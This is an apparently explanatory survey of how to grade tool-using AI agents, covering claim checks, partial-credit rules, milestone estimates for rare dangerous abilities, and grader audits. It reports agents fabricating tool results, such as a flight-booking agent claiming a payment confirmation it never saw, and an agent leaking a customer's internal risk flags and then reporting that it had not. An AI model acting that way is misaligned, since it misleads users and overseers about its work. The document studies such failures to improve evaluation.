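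A flight-booking run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* shows why it matters where a reported value came from. The agent had to book flights on a website through a browser tool and add them to a calendar. It clicked "Pay" on the payment page, and the tool's reply included an instruction to take a snapshot, which is a description of the current page. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. No tool result contained that message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form.

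The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two real events in Google Calendar with flight numbers, times, the reservation number HT001492 and the status "confirmed". It told the user that the booking was complete and that both flights were in the calendar.

The statement about the calendar was true, and a milestone that required two calendar events would have passed. Checking the booking site's database would have shown whether a reservation existed. Without access to that database, a program could still have searched the tool results for the reservation details and found them missing, because the agent had never observed them.

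The check should require a value to appear in a tool result before the agent first uses it. Once the agent had written HT001492 into the calendar, the calendar tool could return the number in its reply, and a program that searched the whole log would find it there and accept it.

Some claims concern the agent's own messages. In another run from the study, a customer who wanted a refund had internal risk flags on file, and the agent had to pass the case to a supervisor without revealing them. It listed the flags in a message to the customer, including a "critical" risk level, and then reported that it had not revealed them. Only the message to the customer shows that this report was false. A program could search the message for the names of the internal fields, but it would miss a paraphrase such as "our records mark you as high-risk".

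Numbers also need careful checking. Gurram tested a simple monitor that stopped any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. It stopped some answers by mistake because it also picked up list numbering and parts of dates. Such a monitor can also miss mistakes. If an agent looks up the weather in two cities and swaps their temperatures, both numbers still appear in the tool results. A program would have to link each number to its city to detect the swap.

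### Gurram's validator

Gurram combined checks on tool calls, state and agents' claims in one validator with four components, and used it to re-score 33,583 runs by 13 agents. The agents had worked with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping.

| Component | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Tools | Every required call has a matching executed call, in the right order where order matters |
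| Parameters | The executed arguments of those calls are correct |
| State | The successful writes are exactly the required ones (only for tasks that change something) |
| Answer | All required values are present, and every recognised value comes from a correct tool result, the user's request or a simple calculation such as an average |

A run is correct only if it passes every component that applies. The validator also records why a run failed, for example because the agent used wrong parameters or reported a result without making a tool call. Full logs survived for only 20,910 runs. For the rest, which came from open-weight models, the validator could check only the answer. This check is more lenient. On 1,040 runs scored both ways, it passed 49.4%, while the full validator passed 41.5%.

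The benchmark stored a reference sequence of calls for each task, but in 360 of 945 tasks it contradicted the request. The software that generated the tasks had often drawn one random value for the request and another for the reference, so a user might ask for a three-day forecast while the reference specified five days. Some references also ignored conditions such as "if it is in stock". Before scoring, Gurram therefore wrote programs to derive the correct calls from each request. Using the stored sequences instead would have lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%, a far larger difference than any normalisation choice made.

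Gurram then replayed every successful call whose result should depend only on its arguments. All 10,396 replayed results matched the log, apart from run dates in forecasts. This shows that the program can recompute what a correct call would have returned, but not that it interprets each request correctly.

In another test, the validator agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 67 of 85 runs. One person checked the 18 disagreements against the replayed tool results and sided with the validator in 16 and with neither in two. In eight of the 18 runs, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result. In four, it had correctly declined to act, for example because a calendar slot was taken, and the annotators had marked it wrong.

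The annotators were at a disadvantage because their references described the task but didn't contain the answer. The review also used the same tool results as the validator, so both could make the same mistake. Nobody gave the 67 agreements the same review, although the annotators and the validator could both have been wrong about them. The 16 to 0 result is therefore good evidence that the labels were poor, but it doesn't give the validator's error rate.

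### How the choice of grader changed the results

Both older scoring methods used the same poor references. Text matching passed an answer if it contained the opening of the reference or one of a few words from it, so the word "weather" was enough to match the reference "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The other method used a panel of three models, which compared the answer with the reference and took a majority vote. The table gives the percentage of runs that each method passed, with 306 runs for every model except o3-mini, which had 35.

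| Model | Validator | Text matching | Panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1 | 54.3 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.5 | 60.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.1 | 68.3 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7 | 52.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5.6 | 63.4 | 29.4 |

Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tools in 94% of its runs. Its answers still mentioned the right city or event, so text matching passed most of them. Text matching also ranked o3-mini second from last, although the validator ranked it first.

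Gurram next measured how much one wrong argument affects the error rate. In each of 1,085 pairs of runs, the same model attempted the same task twice. In one run of each pair, the harness intercepted the first tool call and changed an argument to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. The error rate measured with the validator rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. With the panel of models, the error rate rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance, and with text matching, it fell by 3.2 points.

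In 351 of the pairs, neither run executed a tool, so the altered argument could not have had any effect. In the 376 pairs where the run with the altered argument executed calls without a validation error, the increase was 44.7 points with the validator and 9.6 points with the panel.

Part of the validator's increase comes from its own rules, because a run fails the parameter check if the agent never repeats the call with the right value. This was the first failure in 157 of the 286 pairs that went from correct to wrong. In 152 of those 157, the agent had originally requested the right argument, so a check of requested arguments would have passed the call. But in 135 of the 157, the answer also contained values that the correct tool results didn't support. Leaving out the other 22 would still leave an overall increase of about 20 points.

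The panel's low figure is weak evidence about model graders in general. These graders didn't receive the log or the correct temperature, so they couldn't tell London's weather from Manchester's unless the answer named the city. They also marked 67.2% of the unaltered runs as wrong, which left less room for an increase. Their instructions also affected their grades. Across 17 combinations of model and prompt, agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

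### Results without a tool call

Gurram also counted runs in which an agent reported a tool's result without having executed any call. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum figures, because the rule used to detect such reports missed about a third of the cases that GPT-4.1-mini found. GPT-4.1-mini rarely disagreed with the cases the rule did flag.

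The harness encouraged this behaviour by letting a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response. If both were present, it accepted the answer and never executed the call. Of the 469 proprietary-model runs in which no call was executed, 462 ended this way. The model had requested the weather and then written down a temperature without waiting for the result. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of its runs in this harness but in 93.5% when using its built-in call format. The harness also didn't show the models which arguments each tool took. When Gurram added that information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

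Simulating the tools seems to have mattered less for fabrication. In a separate pilot, four OpenAI models each attempted 80 tasks with simulated tools and again with real ones, such as web search. They fabricated results in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. This comparison doesn't cover the altered arguments, and a real service may return stale or incomplete data that makes a wrong argument harder to notice.

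A tester can prevent much of this fabrication by changing the harness to stop the model's output once the model has written a tool call, or to reject any final answer that comes with a call still waiting to run. The claim check is still necessary because the flight-booking agent made up the confirmation even though it had received results from its tools.

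## Giving credit for partial progress

A task usually needs several checks, with an average of 6.9 per task in *OpenComputer*. A tester has to combine their results into one score, and the scoring rule determines how much partial progress counts. An agent that passes six of seven checks has done more than one that passes none, but the user may find both results equally useless.

### One run under five rules

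Suppose a customer wants the 9:40 flight to Chicago with a window seat and one bag, and the receipt sent to her employer. The agent books the flight but assigns an aisle seat, doesn't send the receipt, and quotes a fare without the bag fee. The test's author assigned each check points based on its importance and marked three checks as required.

| | Check | Points | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
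| 1 | The agent opens the customer's record | 1 | | Pass |
| 2 | The agent verifies her identity | 3 | Yes | Pass |
| 3 | A search returns the 9:40 flight | 1 | | Pass |
| 4 | A reservation exists on that flight | 4 | Yes | Pass |
| 5 | The reservation has her phone number | 2 | | Pass |
| 6 | Her card has one charge, for the right amount | 3 | Yes | Pass |
| 7 | The reservation has a window seat | 1 | | Fail |
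| 8 | The reservation includes one bag | 1 | | Pass |
| 9 | Her employer receives the receipt | 2 | | Fail |
| 10 | The closing message gives the right fare | 2 | | Fail |

The next table shows this run's score under five rules. The last column shows the scores for a second run, identical except that the agent also skips the identity check.

| Rule | Question it answers | Score | Score without the identity check |
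|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Did the agent do the whole job? | 0 | 0 |
| Share of checks passed | How many of the listed requirements did it meet? | 7/10 = 0.70 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Weighted checks | How much of what matters did it do? | 15/20 = 0.75 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Furthest milestone | How far did it get? | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Required checks first | Is the result acceptable and, if so, how complete are the extras? | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0 |

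The weighted score is Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the weight of a check and *sᵢ* is its result, from 0 to 1. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, reports this score alongside the share of tasks in which every required check passes. The weighted score distinguishes runs that almost succeed from runs that fail early, while all-or-nothing scoring counts both simply as failures.

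Under the furthest-milestone rule, the missed window seat doesn't lower the score because the agent passed a later check. A stricter version stops counting at the first failure, which gives the first run 0.60 and the second 0.10. The choice matters less when a task has only one route. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) scores agents on hacking challenges that each have a single solution path, so the number of checkpoints an agent completes is also a fair measure of how far it got.

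Under the last rule, any failed required check brings the score to zero. If all the required checks pass, the score is the average of the other checks. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, uses this rule. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, rejects it as too harsh. In one of its examples, an agent added the right circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place, and the rule would have given no credit. *PPT-Eval* therefore uses a modified formula that keeps the critical checks important but gives proportional credit. That makes sense for a drawing that someone can finish by hand, but less sense for an identity check, because the airline would not want a high score to hide that the agent skipped it.

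Prerequisites can also make one failure count for more. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), as in DynSTEER, a check fails automatically if a check it depends on has failed. If the reservation depended on the identity check and everything later depended on the reservation, the second run would pass only checks 1 and 3 and score 0.20.

Even the plain share depends on how the author divides the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) groups small steps into checkpoints and calculates three partial scores. If the first six checks above form one checkpoint, "booking", and the last four form another, "extras", the first run scores 0.50 for checkpoints passed in full, 0.625 for the average fraction of steps passed in each checkpoint, and 0.70 for the fraction of all steps passed. The last measure gives more weight to checkpoints with more steps, so an author who splits the booking into twelve steps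 doubles its weight relative to the extras without changing the task.

When there isn't enough evidence to decide a checklist item, *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) leaves that item out of the calculation. If the log didn't show whether the seat was by a window or whether the receipt arrived, the first run would score 7/8, or 0.88, instead of 0.70. The benchmark therefore also reports the share of the checklist that could be decided from the log, along with a measure that shows whether a high-scoring run included a violation.

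### TheAgentCompany and AgentBoard

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company in which agents browse internal websites, write code and message colleagues. Each of its 175 tasks has checkpoints that carry points according to their importance. Most are short programs that inspect files, websites or the agent's actions, and a language model judges the rest. The score for a task is

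S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

where S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The booking run would get 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. An agent that missed only one of the 20 points would get 0.475, and a complete run gets 1. Xu and colleagues wanted to reward progress while still giving a strong incentive to finish, and the formula does this by keeping every incomplete run below one half.

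The completion bonus makes average scores harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the published results, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3%. These figures imply that it earned about 48% of all available points, and about 26% of the points on tasks it failed. The results are now old, but the same calculation works for any score that uses this formula.

The authors set the point values by judgment, and someone who had not written the task reviewed them for consistency. The whole benchmark took about 3,000 hours of work. A condition can also be true for the wrong reason. In one task, the agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that person's name. A checkpoint that looked only at the recipient's name would have given credit.

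Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, measure progress by how close the agent has come to the goal. After step *t*, the progress rate is

*r*_t = max over *i* ≤ *t* of (1/*K*) × Σ *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*_k)

where *s*ᵢ is the state after step *i*, *g*₁ to *g*_K are the subgoals, and *f* is 1 if the state matches the subgoal and 0 if not. For a clean egg in the microwave, the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the rate from 0 to 0.25. In tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, a program instead measures the similarity between the current state and the goal.

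To test the measure, four of the authors rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight tasks without seeing the automatic scores. The automatic scores had a correlation above 0.95 with their average rating on every task. This is strong evidence that the program applies its authors' idea of progress consistently, but weaker evidence that other people would share that idea. Correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

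Ma and colleagues argue that progress separates models better than success does. This was true of weak models such as Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks but had progress rates of 18.9% and 24.6%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success separated GPT-4 and Lemur-70B better than progress did. GPT-4 completed 39.0% of tasks and Lemur-70B 11.6%, but their progress rates were 76.5% and 71.8%. Partial credit is most useful when hardly any runs succeed, and it can hide a large difference in completion rates when most runs get part of the way.

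### When partial credit changes the ranking

*OpenComputer* scores each run by the fraction of its checks that pass in the final state. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, since a completed task earns full credit.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average credit | Average credit on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 76.6% | 34% |
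| Kimi K2.6 | 58.8% | 70.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32.3% | 59.4% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 37.0% | 25% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 10.9% | 38.1% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.8% | 31.7% | 26% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 5.7% | 27.8% | 23% |

Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate was 5.5 points higher than EvoCUA-8B's, but it earned 1.1 points less credit, so which one ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. With 1,000 tasks, chance could easily explain the gap in credit but is unlikely to explain the gap in completion. The safest reading is that Gemini 3 Flash finishes more tasks and that the two earn about the same credit.

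The effect is larger at the top of the table, where GPT-5.4 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.9 points on completion but by 11.8 on credit, because GPT-5.4 met most of the requirements even on tasks it failed. This partial progress matters much more if a person will finish the work than if nobody will look at it again.

Partial credit can't replace the completion rate, because it doesn't show how failed checks are spread across tasks. With an average of 6.9 checks per task, GPT-5.4 would have completed only about 43% of tasks if it had passed each check independently with a probability of 88.4%. It completed 68.3%, so its failures must have clustered in a minority of tasks. Another agent could earn the same credit but complete hardly any tasks if it missed one small requirement in almost every task.

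In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, the leading model also depends on the measure. On multi-turn conversation tasks, a Claude Opus model had the most full passes with either of two models as the grader. It also had the highest average credit under one grader, but under the other a Gemini model led by 0.571 to 0.566. *Bank-World* treats the differences on these tasks as inconclusive, which is sensible with only 25 tasks.

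### The case for all or nothing

CRMAgentBench, Salesforce's benchmark for agents that manage customer records, gives no partial credit. A run passes only if the tools, arguments, order and final state are all correct and the agent takes no forbidden actions and makes no unintended changes. Banerjee defends this in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* with two cases. In one, the agent refunds the correct invoice but also changes another customer's record. In the other, it retrieves the right campaign data after calling a tool its instructions prohibited. Both runs would pass most checks, but a company could not accept either.

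These cases are a better reason to make some checks required than to end partial credit. A rule that gives zero for any forbidden event or unintended change would also reject both runs, and it could still distinguish an agent that stopped halfway from one that never started. All-or-nothing scoring is easier to defend in tasks where half the work is worthless or harmful to the customer. For example, an agent that cancels the old flight and then fails to book the new one passes some checks but leaves the customer without a flight.

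Strict scoring also makes reliability easier to measure. CRMAgentBench reports pass^k, which a tester can calculate from passes and failures but not from average credit.

The usual objection to strict pass-or-fail scores is that they can't distinguish between agents that all fail. Salesforce had the opposite problem, because the best models scored close to 100% on earlier versions of its tests. It added harder tasks, such as one that omits a campaign's ID, so the agent has to find it before looking up the campaign's results. The strongest model completed 96% of the easy tasks and 66% of the hard ones. At those rates, pass-or-fail scores can still show differences between models.

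Partial credit also gives a model grader more chances to award unearned marks. In pilot tests for *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model grader sometimes gave positive scores to empty outputs or to runs without the required files. In the full benchmark of 9,218 runs, fixed rules flagged suspicious scores and a second model reviewed them against the log and files. This audit cut 143 scores to zero. It looked only for unearned credit, so it would not have found scores that were too low.

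### What milestone counts miss

An agent gets no credit for useful work it does between two milestones. If it compares twenty fares and rules out the unsuitable ones before it runs out of steps, it scores the same as an agent that stopped after the first search. Ma and colleagues found the original subgoals of ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, too sparse and unevenly weighted, so they wrote new ones. More milestones give a finer measure of progress, but each one also ties the score more closely to a particular way of doing the task.

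Fixed milestones become a problem when an agent takes a route the author didn't list, such as changing an existing reservation to the 9:40 flight instead of making a new one. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals. This makes scores fairer within the benchmark, but an airline can't edit its customers' requests this way.

Equal credit for each milestone also suggests that the steps are equally hard. For example, opening a fridge earns as much credit as cleaning an egg. Weighting milestones by importance doesn't solve this, since a step can be both vital and easy. A tester can measure difficulty by counting how many of the runs that reached a milestone also passed the next one.

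Some checks pass before the agent does anything. If three of ten do, an agent that does nothing scores 0.30. The tester can find these checks by running all of them on the untouched environment. If *S*₀ is the starting score and *S* the final one, then (*S* − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀) gives the share of the remaining work that the agent completed. For a final score of 0.70, this is 0.57. The formula doesn't suit checks that something stayed unchanged, such as another customer's booking, because these should pass at the start. They are better treated as requirements that earn no credit.

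An agent can also undo its own progress, for example by booking the flight and then cancelling it by mistake. *AgentBoard* keeps the highest level reached, so the agent keeps its credit for the reservation. *OpenComputer* checks the final state and would give no credit for it. Keeping the highest level is better for finding out what an agent can do, while checking the final state is better for finding out what the customer received.

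Finally, very different runs can earn the same partial credit, like the two ToolSandbox runs that both scored 0.5 although only one agent texted the wrong person. Testers who report partial credit should therefore also publish which checks failed and how often.

### Estimating success that is too rare to observe

Sometimes a tester wants to estimate an agent's chance of full success on a task where it almost never succeeds. This happens in tests of dangerous abilities, such as an agent's ability to acquire resources or set up infrastructure for itself. Even a 1% chance may matter there, but measuring it directly could take hundreds of runs, which is expensive for a long task.

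Milestones offer a way to estimate the chance from shorter attempts. The tester starts the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies the results. For a task with five milestones, this might give

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

With a 1.5% chance of success, a set of 100 full runs would contain no successes about 22% of the time (0.985¹⁰⁰). The average share of milestones passed would be 22.5%, fifteen times the chance of finishing, so ordinary partial credit can't replace this calculation.

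The estimate is more precise because every stage gets enough attempts. In full runs, only 6% of attempts would reach the last stage. With 100 attempts from each of the five starting points, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points. If full runs stop at the first failure, the same 500 stage attempts would be enough for about 237 full runs, with a standard error of about 0.8 points.

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced this method for language-model agents in 2024. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) compares it to subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the chance of rare failures. In that paper, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues prove that, if all the milestones are necessary, the method's estimate varies no more than an estimate based on the same number of full runs. But the method assumes that the agent can succeed only by completing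 every milestone in the set order.

Højmark and colleagues tested this assumption on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 full runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone. They chose tasks in which each step depended on the last, which should have favoured the method. The method worked well when a full run counted as a success only if the agent also submitted every intermediate answer in order. Under that rule, the actual success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks.

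When only the final answer counted, the actual rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. Agents were reaching correct answers by routes that the milestones excluded. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to be larger in complex work, such as fixing several bugs in a big program, where an agent could fix them in any order. When the tasks test a dangerous ability, underestimating the rate makes the agent look safer than it is.

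The choice of starting state can also make scores misleading. Google DeepMind started later stages from a human-written solution, while Højmark and colleagues mostly want states the agent could reach itself, and sampled them from runs that had passed the previous milestone. An agent that gets through the first stage with messy code may do worse at the second than it would from an expert's clean version, or better if it understands its own code more easily.

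*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a tester can conclude when an agent fails every attempt. On one of Google DeepMind's tasks, which had four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. The published upper bound on the chance of completing the task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700, whereas forty failed attempts at the full task would give an upper bound of about 9%. The published bound is lower mostly because it multiplies the probabilities for the four milestones together, which is valid only if the agent must pass all four to complete the task.

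That bound also applies to a single trial, while a deployed agent may try many times. The risk then depends on how much progress the agent loses after each failure. Suppose the agent has a small chance *p* of passing each of *k* milestones and makes *B* attempts at individual milestones. The chance of finishing is roughly *Bp*^k if every failure sends the agent back to the start, and (*Bp*)^k/*k*! if it keeps the milestones it has passed. With four milestones, doubling the attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

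From the forty failures above, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts the agent could make while the tester remains 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is below 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if failures erase all progress and only 10 if they erase none. An agent that can save its files between attempts is closer to the second case.

Both limits assume that the agent succeeds at least as often from prepared states as it would at any point in deployment, whatever has happened before. This assumption can fail when one cause affects several milestones. Suppose an agent understands a task correctly in 10% of runs and passes both milestones in those runs, but passes neither in the rest. Separate tests would measure 10% at each milestone and give an estimate of 1%, although the agent finishes the task 10% of the time. Before relying on the method for a rare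 success, a tester can try it on easier versions of the task, where the agent finishes often enough to compare the estimate with full runs.

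## Testing the checks and finding their errors

People usually write a code check before any agent has attempted the task, so it may fail correct work that they didn't foresee or pass incorrect work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that these errors have different effects. False passes inflate the scores of weak agents and can reinforce bad behaviour if a developer uses the grades as rewards in training. False fails lower scores and can slow training, but they don't reward failure.

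Testers need to measure false fails and false passes separately, because a single accuracy figure may not show which error a grader tends to make. In one comparison from that paper, the F1 scores of two model graders, Archipelago and Gandalf, were too close to tell apart. But Archipelago rejected about 45 more human-accepted criteria than Gandalf each time it graded the test set. A third grader, AAAJ, accepted about 181 more human-rejected criteria than Gandalf.

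### Runs with a known verdict

Before evaluating any agent, a tester can catch many errors in the checks by grading runs whose correct verdict is already clear. The table lists some of these runs for the booking task, in which a customer wants the 9:40 flight to Chicago on 12 May and the airline requires an identity check.

| Run | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A reference run that verifies the customer, finds the flight and books it | Pass | The task is impossible or a check is wrong |
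| The same booking by an agent that lists every flight that day instead of filtering by time | Pass | The checks demand one particular route |
| The reference run without the booking call | Fail | No check requires the reservation |
| The reference run with a booking for 13 May | Fail | The checks ignore the date |
| The reference run with a second charge to the card | Fail | The checks miss unwanted changes |
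| No tool calls and no reply | Fail | The checks already pass on the starting state |
| No tool calls and the message "Your flight has been booked" | Fail | The grader believes the agent's claim |

Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, to show that the task can be solved and that the graders accept a working solution. Reference solutions can also show how high a score an agent can realistically get. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, the task authors' materials scored 96.2% on average under the rubrics.

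If nobody has written a reference solution, a pass rate of zero is a useful warning that a task may be broken. Anthropic says that with current models, a task that fails in all of many attempts usually is. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 tasks for version 2.1, after which every task had been solved. In one of the 28, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect. A person can also attempt the suspicious tasks. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents with emotional users, a human using the same kind of tools completed selected tasks that the models had failed in every attempt.

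A reference run can't reveal an error that it shares with the checks. If the task's author misreads the request, the reference run and the expected state will both be wrong, and the run will pass. A second person should therefore solve the task from the instructions alone, as one of ToolSandbox's experts did. *τ-Emotion-Bench* replayed its reference runs, also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, and found 101 that needed correction.

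Correct runs by other routes are harder to collect, because the author has to think of routes they missed when writing the checks. Runs by several different agents and people help. Whenever an expert overturns a false fail, the tester can save that run and require every later version of the checks to pass it. These runs deserve particular effort because false fails seem to be the more common error in some settings. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had language models write graders for existing benchmarks and found that the finished graders erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

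### Breaking runs and deleting checks

Before judging those graders, Zhang and colleagues tested which of the benchmarks' official verdicts they could trust, using runs that were correct, empty or slightly damaged. For τ²-bench, they removed the last action that changed the database from an agent's run. For SWE-bench Verified, they removed one of the added lines from the correct code fix. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, similarly cuts off a human's recorded run just before the last required action. Slightly damaged runs are much better tests than nonsense runs, which almost any check would reject.

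A damaged run can still be correct, so Zhang and colleagues checked by hand every run whose official verdict differed from the intended one. They also graded the runs three times and required the same verdicts each time.

Another of their tests finds gaps in the collection of test runs. They delete one check from the grader and grade all the runs again. If no verdict changes, no run depends on that check. For the booking task, suppose the tester deletes the check on the flight's date and every damaged run still fails. Either the collection lacks a run that is correct except for the date, or another check already covers the date and this one is redundant. Programmers use the same idea, called mutation testing, to find out whether their tests would detect a bug.

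### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench with an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had completed about 35% of the airline tasks. The tasks that the empty responses passed ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader only requires the database to stay unchanged. An agent that copied the whole database into its reply would pass a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, because their checks search the reply for text that the database contains.

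Zhu and colleagues describe the 38% as an overestimate of performance, which is true for an agent that does nothing. But a capable agent that looks up the reservation and refuses the change deserves its pass. The size of the overestimate for a real agent depends on how many of its refusals came from understanding the policy, which the final database doesn't record. A milestone for looking up the reservation and a check for a refusal would separate most of the deserved passes from the rest.

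The do-nothing test is part of a wider effort called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers three things:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability under test.
- **Outcome validity:** a run passes if, and only if, the agent has completed the task.
- **Reporting:** the benchmark's authors disclose its weaknesses and explain how they affect the scores.

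Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with reporting. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points, which would require the agent to have completed all 13 if the websites had not changed.

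CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, had the opposite problem. One of its checks tried to detect a certain kind of attack by looking for the command SLEEP in the database log. The word could appear there even if the database never executed the command, so the check needed to read the part of the log that shows what happened. This error raised the measured success rate by 32.5 points.

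### The audit of 496 tasks

Runs with known verdicts can reveal only the errors that a tester thought to look for. To find other errors, experts have to judge ordinary agent runs. In one audit, three experts read the full record of one run for each of 496 tasks, including the request, tool calls, results, state changes and final reply. Vaghasiya and colleagues compared the experts' verdicts with the benchmarks' own and found 92 disagreements.

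| Benchmark | Main grader | Tasks | Disagreements | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Code checks and statements about the conversation | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model grader | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Code checks | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model grader | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 17% for τ²-bench and from 22% to 40% for LiveMCPBench, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. But the table doesn't show that code checks are better than model graders in general, because each kind of grader has a good and a bad result, and the tasks were different.

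Vaghasiya and colleagues sort the errors into classes, and one disagreement can belong to several.

| Grader | Class of error | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Brittle state comparison | A difference that doesn't matter to the user fails the run |
| Code | Fixed route | The checks accept only one way of doing the task |
| Code | Wrong answer key | The expected state or answer is itself incorrect |
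| Code | Text search | The reply lacks an exact string |
| Code | Incomplete requirements | The checks leave out something the task needs |
| Model | Changing rubric | The grader invents new criteria each time |
| Model | Imagined completion | The grader credits work that the agent didn't do |
| Model | Answer-only scoring | The grader ignores how the agent got its answer |
| Model | Unstable verdicts | The same run can pass once and fail the next time |
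| Model | Departure from the published method | The software grades differently from the paper's description |

The audit doesn't include a count for each class, so a tester can't use it to decide which to fix first. The graders' error messages don't help much either. In a sample of 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, 20 of the 25 failures had the label "state mismatch". That label covered agents that had skipped a required action, agents that had done the job but left some irrelevant field different, and runs that the grader stopped before the agent could correct an earlier mistake.

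Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-bench, eight were false fails and three were false passes. In one false fail, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The database matched the expected state, and the agent made all five expected tool calls. But the grader failed the run because the final reply did not contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling.

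Accepting more ways of writing the number would not have helped, because the number was wrong. A reference run would have passed if its author had copied 1628 into the closing message. Having a second person work out the answer without seeing the first one offered the best chance of catching the mistake before use. Vaghasiya and colleagues list this case under τ²-bench Retail although it concerns flights, so the 9.8% may not describe retail tasks alone.

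In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The grader required the database to be unchanged and didn't separately require a return, so the run passed, but the experts judged it a failure. An unchanged database would be correct if the store's policy forbids both returns, but even then it wouldn't show whether the agent examined the orders or just gave up. If the policy allows the returns, the author should require them in the final state. If it doesn't, the author can require a look-up of both orders and make a needless transfer a forbidden event.

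### One agent per benchmark

Vaghasiya and colleagues audited each benchmark with a single agent, using Kimi K2.6 for τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 for the other three. The error rates may be quite different for other agents, partly because they depend on how often the agent succeeds. For example, a grader that fails 20% of true successes and passes 2% of true failures will be wrong on 18.2% of runs by an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time, but on 7.4% of runs by an agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time.

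The grader can also wrongly fail some agents more often than others. On Tool-Veritas, the researchers' own benchmark, false fails in 70 runs ranged from none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to six for GPT-4o-mini.

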